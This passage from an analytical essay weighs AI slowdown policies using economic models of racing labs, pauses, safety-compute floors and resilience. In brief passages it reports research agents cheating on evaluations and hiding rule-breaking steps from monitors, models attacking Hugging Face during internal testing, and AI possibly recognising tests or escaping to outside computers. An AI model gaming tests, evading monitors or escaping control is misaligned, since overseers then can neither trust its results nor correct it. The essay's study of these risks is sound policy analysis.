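| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69 months shouldn't be taken as a recommendation, because the model doesn't count what customers lose by waiting and includes no foreign rivals. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose 50%, so the model can't show that competition makes real companies go so fast. It does show that companies can all prefer a slower race and still have good reason not to slow down alone. The gap is smaller when the danger is smaller. With a full-speed risk of 25%, a company acting alone sets a bar about seven times as high as the common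 rule's, and the rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

In the model, safety rules work much less well without a limit on speed. If every company must put 25% of its compute into safety research, all three put the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, it falls to 4%. A real company would need to keep some compute for its customers, so the first result probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up. But they do have an incentive to speed up, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, does nothing to remove it. The accord commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

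### When only one company slows down

A single cautious company lowers the risk in Gan's model, though by much less than a common rule would.

| Cautious company's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if only one company slows | Risk if all three adopt the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little because they are already more likely to win, so extra speed gains them less. If the prize were smaller, they could speed up instead.

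These results are encouraging, but all three companies are equally careful, so the results leave out the most common worry about unilateral restraint, which is that a less careful rival will arrive first. Suppose a careful leader has a 90% chance of arriving first and runs a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, while a careless rival would run a 40% risk. The overall risk is 22%. If slowing down cuts the leader's own risk to 10%, the overall risk still falls unless the rival's chance of arriving first rises above 40%. If the rival would run an 80% risk, that limit is about 23%. These numbers are invented, and they count only the danger from whoever arrives first. They suggest that a leader can usually use part of its lead for safety without raising the overall risk, but that using all of it is a gamble on the rival being nearly as careful.

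When the leader slows down, its rivals also have less to copy, whether they steal its algorithms or train their own models on its models' outputs. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an American slowdown to slow China too. This helps most while the rival is well behind, because a rival that has nearly caught up must rely more on its own research, which the leader's slowdown does little to hold back.

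A company can also use a pause to improve its security and so slow the copying, though it would do better to start before the pause. But security doesn't stop people from leaving. Belrose predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries without a pause or work remotely for employers there.

### Does anyone have to race?

Some people fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one might decide everyone's future. This fear assumes that the reckless laboratory will race whatever anyone else does. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who describes the fear in an essay for TIME, has argued against this assumption for years. She thinks people are too quick to treat the situation as an arms race.

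Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, makes the point with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds it and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds it, there is also some chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 10 units. Grace works through the case where that chance is 50%. Her payoffs imply the following for other values:

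| Chance of catastrophe | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the other player does |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

Only the first row describes an arms race. In the second row, the two players will both build unless they trust each other to hold back, so being able to check on each other matters a great deal.

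AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10% would put the world in the first row. But the payoffs are arbitrary, as Grace says, and they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, the game stops being an arms race once the risk reaches about 8%. The upper limit stays at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in this game. In Gan's model, every developer adds to the danger, which makes holding back more attractive even when others don't. Gan also cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which companies race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in that model.

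Grace even finds a scenario where it's best to go as slowly as possible although the rival is racing. It assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival does no safety work, and that half of the slower side's safety work also protects the rival's AI. By concentrating on safety, the slower side gives up any chance of winning the race but brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more. The argument for going slowly would be much weaker if the rival ignored the research.

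Today's companies and governments are nonetheless plainly racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The fact that other cities are doing it is no evidence that the horses contain treasure. If racing is a mistake, better information might change a rival's mind, whereas in a true arms race it wouldn't.

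Grace thought in 2022 that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested that guess. Several of those leaders publicly agreed that progress should be slower, and Anthropic and OpenAI each held some work back for a while, but the accord they signed did not limit the speed of development. The incentives Gan describes explain this fairly well. Each leader could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be reluctant to go first.

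### Safety research without stronger models

Belrose's main objection in 2023 was that a pause would make alignment research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to test it, find what went wrong and try again. A pause would have limited researchers to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already align pretty well.

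Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions and allow plausible but false ideas to gain acceptance because nobody could test them.

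This 2023 judgment has held up quite well, and Amodei makes much the same point with his comparison to bacteria. But researchers can find plenty of real misbehaviour to investigate in the models of 2026, and they could still study it during a pause. The Hugging Face break-in also makes Belrose's confidence about alignment look premature.

Her objection still has some merit, because stronger models may fail in ways that present ones don't. But in Gan's takeoff model, a one-year pause keeps most of its benefit even if half of what researchers learn no longer applies to the strongest models.

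Belrose also believed that nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability. With gradual progress, each new model is only modestly stronger than the last, and people can use well-tested models to help align the new one. This is a good argument against a long pause that ends abruptly, but hardly one against a speed limit, which would keep the steps small and give researchers longer to learn from each model.

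### Limits that outlive their purpose

In the same 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become an indefinite one. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Other pauses have ended quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

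Barnett thinks an AI pause would probably continue by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety might wait for decades. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, making it more frightening to lift the pause.

Grace finds the idea that research would never restart so implausible that she struggles to argue with it, and she expects any delay to be finite by default. But one of her examples of restraint partly supports Barnett. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year.

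Bostrom also worries about a pause that becomes permanent, partly because people would go on dying of diseases that better AI might cure. The usual reply is that a ban is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. A slowdown is therefore still worth the risk of permanence if

fall in the chance of catastrophe > chance that the limit becomes permanent × badness of a permanent limit

where a badness of 1 means as bad as a catastrophe. If a slowdown would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, it's worth it unless a permanent limit would be more than half as bad as a catastrophe. At 50%, the top of Barnett's range, the threshold is a fifth. (His range is for delays of more than ten years, and many of those would eventually end.) A world that never built stronger AI would miss a great deal, but its people would be alive and could still change their minds.

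That last point fails if the government enforcing the limit becomes a tyranny. Barnett expects the cost of training powerful AI to keep falling until almost anyone can do it. He calculates that even if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Governments would then have to watch more and more people. As an extreme example, he cites Bostrom's scenario in which citizens wear cameras and microphones around their necks.

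Proposals for a shorter slowdown need nothing like this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in huge data centres and sales records show where the rest went. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that ordinary computers would stay unrestricted unless production of consumer chips was heading for about twice its current level. This is a good answer for the next ten years or so, but it is less reassuring about an indefinite halt, which would have to remain effective even when training was much cheaper.

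One precaution is to give any limit an expiry date, so that legislators have to vote to keep it. The law would be better if it also set out in advance how the share of compute allowed for capability research would rise each month after expiry. If the limit ended all at once, companies could use the whole overhang immediately.

### Who gains from the limits?

Some critics distrust calls for a slowdown because of who is making them. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was still preparing to go public. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them as soon as they got in its way.

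Karpf argues that pay would compromise the independence of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there, and one who gets a matching salary from Anthropic's investors is hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. A government could reduce the problem by charging every AI company a fee and paying the evaluators from that money.

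In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he thinks much of what the AI leaders say is reasonable, but that their sincere worry is mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argues that people sincerely believe flattering stories about their own motives, and that struggles over limited resources can push any person, company or country towards grandiosity. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the right people to entrust with AI, so a slowdown that depended on the leading company's good character would be a bad one.

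A limit that companies want because it is profitable could still make everyone safer, however. In Gan's model, the common rule that maximises the companies' joint payoff also cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Agreeing on a limit could also give companies a chance to fix prices or keep out competitors. Gan would distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

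The model also suggests that competition can reduce safety by making companies race harder. Two companies would race less hard than three, putting 11% of their compute into capability research and running a 53% risk. Four or five would put in 95% and run an 81% risk. A government that took this literally might prefer a market with very few AI companies, which would then have enormous power. A speed limit on all companies does more for safety and doesn't require removing any competitors.

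The design of a limit also affects who gains from it. Fixed shares of compute leave less room for favouritism than a cap on assessed risk. A nine-month lag on research models would probably give the public new models before their developers could use them to build better ones, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage. Publishing all capability research immediately would go further, and in Gan's model it removes the race completely because no company can get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

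An international agreement can shift power too. Forethought estimates that Plan A would raise China's share of the world's compute from 8% to 20% by 2040 and cut America's from 80% to 35%, and the best algorithms would be public. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much more likely to win the race that followed, and Forethought fears that this could lead to a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A would lower the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination. It would prefer a version that kept the present balance between the two countries, but China would have little reason to sign it.

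## How does a slowdown compare with other ways of reducing the risk?

A government that can limit capability research can instead require companies to do more safety research without slowing them down. That would create no compute overhang and no company would lose its lead, so it would be the better policy if it protected people equally well. Gan compares the two policies in the takeoff model, where full speed means an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% risk of catastrophe.

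### Six rules in one model

The mildest of the six rules is a safety floor. The developer moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged, so AI reaches every level of capability on the original date. Gan sets the other five rules to delay development by a year. The last two columns use different assumptions about how productive safety research is, but keep the full-speed risk at 75%.

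| Rule | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive | Risk if it is 1.5 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% of compute for safety, 7.7% for capability research | 16.4% | 59.7% | 6.9% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20.2% | 54.2% | 9.5% |
| Safety floor, no delay | 45.9% | 67.6% | 34.0% |
| Pause, with all compute moved to customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 58.3% |
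| Ceiling on monthly risk | 64.5% | 99.5% | 14.9% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 68.2% | 87.1% | 54.7% |

How the developer uses its compute during a pause matters more than the pause itself. A year's pause lowers the risk by 55 percentage points if the compute used for capability research goes to safety, but by only 12 if all the compute goes to customers. Without dedicated compute, people learn about safety at half the usual speed. A safety floor lowers the risk more than a pause in which all the compute goes to customers, and it doesn't delay anything.

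The ceiling and the lag do badly because they delay development at a late stage, when the models in use are already dangerous. If safety research is unproductive, the developer spends many months using those models and learns little, so the rules make a catastrophe more likely. If research is productive, the ceiling becomes one of the better rules. For a government that doesn't know how productive safety research is, a ceiling is therefore a much bigger gamble than a safety floor.

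### Checking the safety floor

A safety share of 25%, up from the usual 5%, reproduces the 45.9% in the table. The half of safety learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the square root of the safety share, so learning speeds up by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(25/5) = 1.62

Over 18 months, the extra 0.62 adds about as much knowledge as 11 more months of ordinary safety research. A 12-month pause with the usual safety share adds 12 months, so the two options produce nearly the same amount.

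The safety floor produces the extra knowledge gradually, but this matters less than one might expect because most of the danger comes at the end of the takeoff period. The extra knowledge cuts the hazard by 55% by month 15 and by 62% by month 18. Over the whole takeoff, the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.614, which gives a 45.9% probability of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.614)).

The worked example of a year's pause, with the usual safety share and no growth in compute, ended at 40%, so the pause does better by about six points. That margin is small, given that both figures depend on the 40% guess used to build the model.

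The safety floor would also reduce customers' share of compute from 45% to 25%. Because Gan values services by the square root of compute, customers would lose about a quarter of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or 0.8% over five years. The floor would also be a big change for the companies. In one week of 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety.

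### How much does extra compute buy?

Nobody has measured the square root either, so the next table recalculates the safety floor with other exponents. The pause stays at 40% because it doesn't change the safety share.

| Exponent on safety compute | Speed of learning | Extra learning, in ordinary months | Risk under the safety floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.19 | 3 | 66% |
| 0.5 (assumed) | × 1.62 | 11 | 46% |
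| 0.75 | × 2.17 | 21 | 26% |
| 1 | × 3 | 36 | 11% |

The safety floor beats the pause if the exponent is above about 0.58, so a slightly more optimistic assumption would reverse the ranking. The exponent depends on how well money can replace time, the question raised earlier. The more alignment depends on long sequences of experiments, the lower the exponent and the better the pause looks.

It is fairer to compare the two options when customers lose the same amount of service. Gan searches for the best plan for a fixed loss of customer services, first when safety research can expand only by cutting those services, and then when capability research can be cut as well. The result depends on whether customers can use the compute that capability research frees up when the takeoff period ends.

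| Services lost during the takeoff period | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research also slows and customers can use the freed compute | Risk if research also slows and they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Slowing research adds almost nothing when the budget is small, but when the budget is large and customers have little compute left to give up, slowing it by three to five months lowers the risk by another 9 to 15 percentage points. Doing more of the safety work early also helps. At the smallest budget, giving safety a constant share of compute leaves a risk of 57.7%, while starting with more than a third and then reducing it leaves 51%. Early in the takeoff period, customers lose little because the models are weaker and there is less compute, and the knowledge gained then protects against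 nearly all the danger.

These results assume that capability research uses half of all compute. If it uses more than 64%, slowing it becomes the cheaper source of safety compute even at the smallest budget. In the Anthropic accounts mentioned earlier, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be above or below 64%.

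A government would have to choose a rule before knowing most of this. Gan finds that at the smallest budget, a well-chosen fixed rule comes within 0.15 points of one chosen with full knowledge, as long as safety research doesn't also speed up capability research. If it does, and customers can use the freed compute, the fixed rule can be up to 5.9 points worse. So it may be more urgent to find out how much safety research helps capability than to measure exactly how well it reduces danger.

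### Why delay and research reinforce each other

Slowing capability research and giving a larger share of compute to safety work better together. According to Gan's paper on competing companies, the risk is 47% when capability research is held to 7.7% of compute and safety gets the usual 5%. Raising the safety share to 25% lowers the risk to 16%. The slowdown removes 37% of the risk when the safety share is small and 64% when it is large. In percentage points, the two reductions are much closer, at 28 and 30, because a larger safety share leaves less risk for the slowdown to remove.

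Better research methods have a similar effect. In the next table, safety research becomes more productive while the models stay equally dangerous, so the risk at full speed falls too. The figures come from applying Gan's equations to the worked example of a one-year pause.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk after a one-year pause | Fall in percentage points |
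|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| × 0.5 | 94% | 81% | 13 |
| × 1 | 75% | 40% | 35 |
| × 2 | 32% | 6% | 26 |
| × 3 | 11% | 1% | 10 |
| × 4 | 5% | 1% | 4 |

A one-year pause is most valuable when safety research is moderately productive. An extra year adds little if research achieves very little, or if it is so productive that a developer can make most of the necessary progress at full speed. People who are very pessimistic or very optimistic about alignment research therefore both have reason to give a one-year pause lower priority, though the pessimists may want a much longer one.

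The table also shows that more productive safety research could reduce the risk more than a slowdown. Doubling its productivity without any delay would leave a 32% risk, which is lower than the risk after a year's pause with today's methods. The hope of doing that now rests largely on AI systems.

### What AI research agents can do

AI agents are already good at some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable failures to correct in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

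Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, submitted it for scoring and tried again. The score combined several tests, and a method earned nothing unless it improved every one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also submitted ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

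Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflected luck. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of the agents' runs for cheating. Some of those agents had built training data to imitate the test, and others had hidden a step that broke the rules. The 2.4% covers only detected cheating, so it is reassuring only if the monitors missed little.

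In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored nearly as well on alignment as the released model. This suggests the approach isn't limited to very small models, although the scores cover only the same ten failures.

These results measure how much an AI model's test scores improved. They don't give the productivity figure required for Gan's model, because nobody knows how much a better score on a deception test lowers the monthly chance of losing control. The agents also worked on problems for which people had already built good tests. A future AI model might fail in ways that nobody has thought to test, or behave well only because it recognises the test.

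The safety research that agents can't speed up limits how much they can reduce the risk. Suppose agents make half of all safety research ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, and that both halves are necessary. Research as a whole then becomes about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). In Gan's model, this would lower the full-speed risk from 75% to about 38%, slightly lower than with a year's pause. If agents can speed up only a fifth of the work, research as a whole becomes about 1.2 times as fast and the risk is still about 65%.

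### Can models judge safety research?

Much of what remains is deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right about 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experts. The other 18 models scored within the margin of error of guessing.

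Even the 60% score is weak evidence of skill. A model that guessed would do that well about 3% of the time, so one of the 19 models tested could easily have done so by luck. But Fable 5 scored only 48% with brief reasoning and improved with longer reasoning, so skill probably explains some of its success.

The models made some fairly crude mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

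Experts also struggled, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements, then kept only pairs where a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. The models therefore failed on what should have been the easier cases. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time, but training a model on judgments that experts don't share would still be hard.

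Poor judgment matters more when mistakes are hard to spot, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that they often will be, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it. The research could contain the same important error throughout and still look convincing to people and to other AI systems, leading a developer to wrongly believe that its next model is safe.

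An error of that kind would also weaken a slowdown. If AI systems spend an extra year producing reassuring but mistaken research, the developer loses that year and becomes wrongly confident. The extra time helps if people use it to check the work, run experiments that could prove it wrong and learn which of their judgments to trust. People do this more slowly than AI systems produce research, so good automation could make time for checking more valuable.

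### The case for a broader set of defences

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early case for other priorities in a 2023 essay, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*. He proposed alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. He called this a playbook instead of a plan because he thought that humanity had a real chance of avoiding catastrophe anyway, and that each kind of work could improve the odds on its own.

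The best argument for security and safety research is that they can work without rivals' cooperation. Good security protects a company's models even if China refuses every agreement, and a training method that makes models more honest is useful however fast capabilities grow. A worldwide slowdown may achieve little if one important country stays out.

But parts of the playbook depend on being able to slow down. A standard has little effect if a company is allowed to continue after failing it. Karnofsky's essay therefore supports combining several measures more than it supports leaving out a slowdown.

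Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, shift attention further from the models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will limit how fast AI changes society. In their view, alignment is only one of many defences, and the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want serious reforms to institutions.

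One argument that a slowdown matters less builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species. On this view, AI takes time to spread even if it is invented quickly, because hospitals still have to run clinical trials and companies have to reorganise before they can use a new model well. Society may then have longer to adapt than capability measurements suggest, which would make the extra time from a slowdown less valuable.

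Resilience has another advantage if powerful models become widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect. A slowdown at the leading companies doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, but better protected hospitals and power stations are harder to attack whichever model an attacker uses, aligned or not.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they object to making slower capability growth the main way to keep society safe, and to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example of the second is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

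Their argument is weaker against dangers that arise before a model reaches the public. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal testing, so slow adoption by customers did not delay them. An AI that escaped its developer's control also wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. But it would still need computers, money and access, and stronger security could make all of those harder to get.

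Kapoor and colleagues also report that when leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If agents remain poor at such work, AI may accelerate capability research less than METR's results suggest. But agents could also do less alignment research, so their weakness isn't simply a reason to worry less.

### Different catastrophes need different measures

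A slowdown and a more resilient society protect against different things. Alignment research is mainly useful against loss of control, because a perfectly obedient model will also obey a terrorist unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Defences against engineered diseases protect people from misuse, but might not stop an AI from taking over its developer's data centres. Information security helps against both, since thieves may want a model for an attack and a model may try to copy itself to outside computers.

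Some harms depend little on how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A pause in capability research would not stop them from installing existing models, and it might even speed up adoption if it moved compute from research to customers.

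How a slowdown compares with other interventions depends heavily on how much of the risk comes from each danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would remove 60% of the risk from loss of control and 10% of the risk from misuse, while a large resilience programme would remove 10% of the risk from loss of control and 50% of the risk from misuse.

| Risk from loss of control | Risk from misuse | Fall from the slowdown | Fall from resilience |
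|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 4% | 10% | 3.4 points | 5.4 points |

Two people could agree completely about what each measure does and still rank the measures differently because they fear different catastrophes. Gan's comparison of rules can't settle such a disagreement, because Gan assumes that the risk of misuse is zero.

### Where the next dollar does the most good

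Resilience may also deserve more money because so few people work on it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that discussion of AI is ambitious and concrete about building and aligning systems but offers little on preparing society for them. The first good team to work on a neglected problem usually finds easier improvements than the hundredth team on a popular one. The same reasoning applies to political campaigns, where early money may pay for the obvious work and later money may achieve much less.

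If every hazard in Gan's model is scaled down so that the full-speed risk is 10% instead of 75%, a safety floor would lower the risk to 4.6%. A law that also limited capability research to 7.7% of compute would lower it to 1.4%. The combined law would be better if it passed, but it would also be harder to pass.

The chances in the table below are invented. The first $10 million spent campaigning for the safety floor makes it 4 percentage points more likely to become law, and each further $10 million adds half as much as the one before. Every $10 million spent campaigning for the combined law makes it 1 percentage point more likely to pass.

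| Spending on one campaign | Fall in risk from the safety-floor campaign | Fall in risk from the combined-law campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 0.22 points | 0.09 points |
| Second $10 million | 0.11 points | 0.09 points |
| Third $10 million | 0.05 points | 0.09 points |

The first $20 million should go to the safety floor, although the combined law would reduce the risk more. The next $10 million should go to the combined law. A donor with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could therefore have different priorities even if they agree on all the facts.

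The answer also depends on what other people are already doing. If the safety floor were certain to pass, adding the limit on capability research would lower the risk by only another 3.2 points, so $10 million spent on the limit would lower it by 0.03 points instead of 0.09. A campaign could also backfire by causing a slowdown that only the most careful company obeyed. If every $10 million brought a 1-point chance of such a slowdown, and it raised the risk by 3 points, the gain would fall from 0.09 points to about 0.06, roughly the same as the gain from the third $10 million spent on the safety floor.
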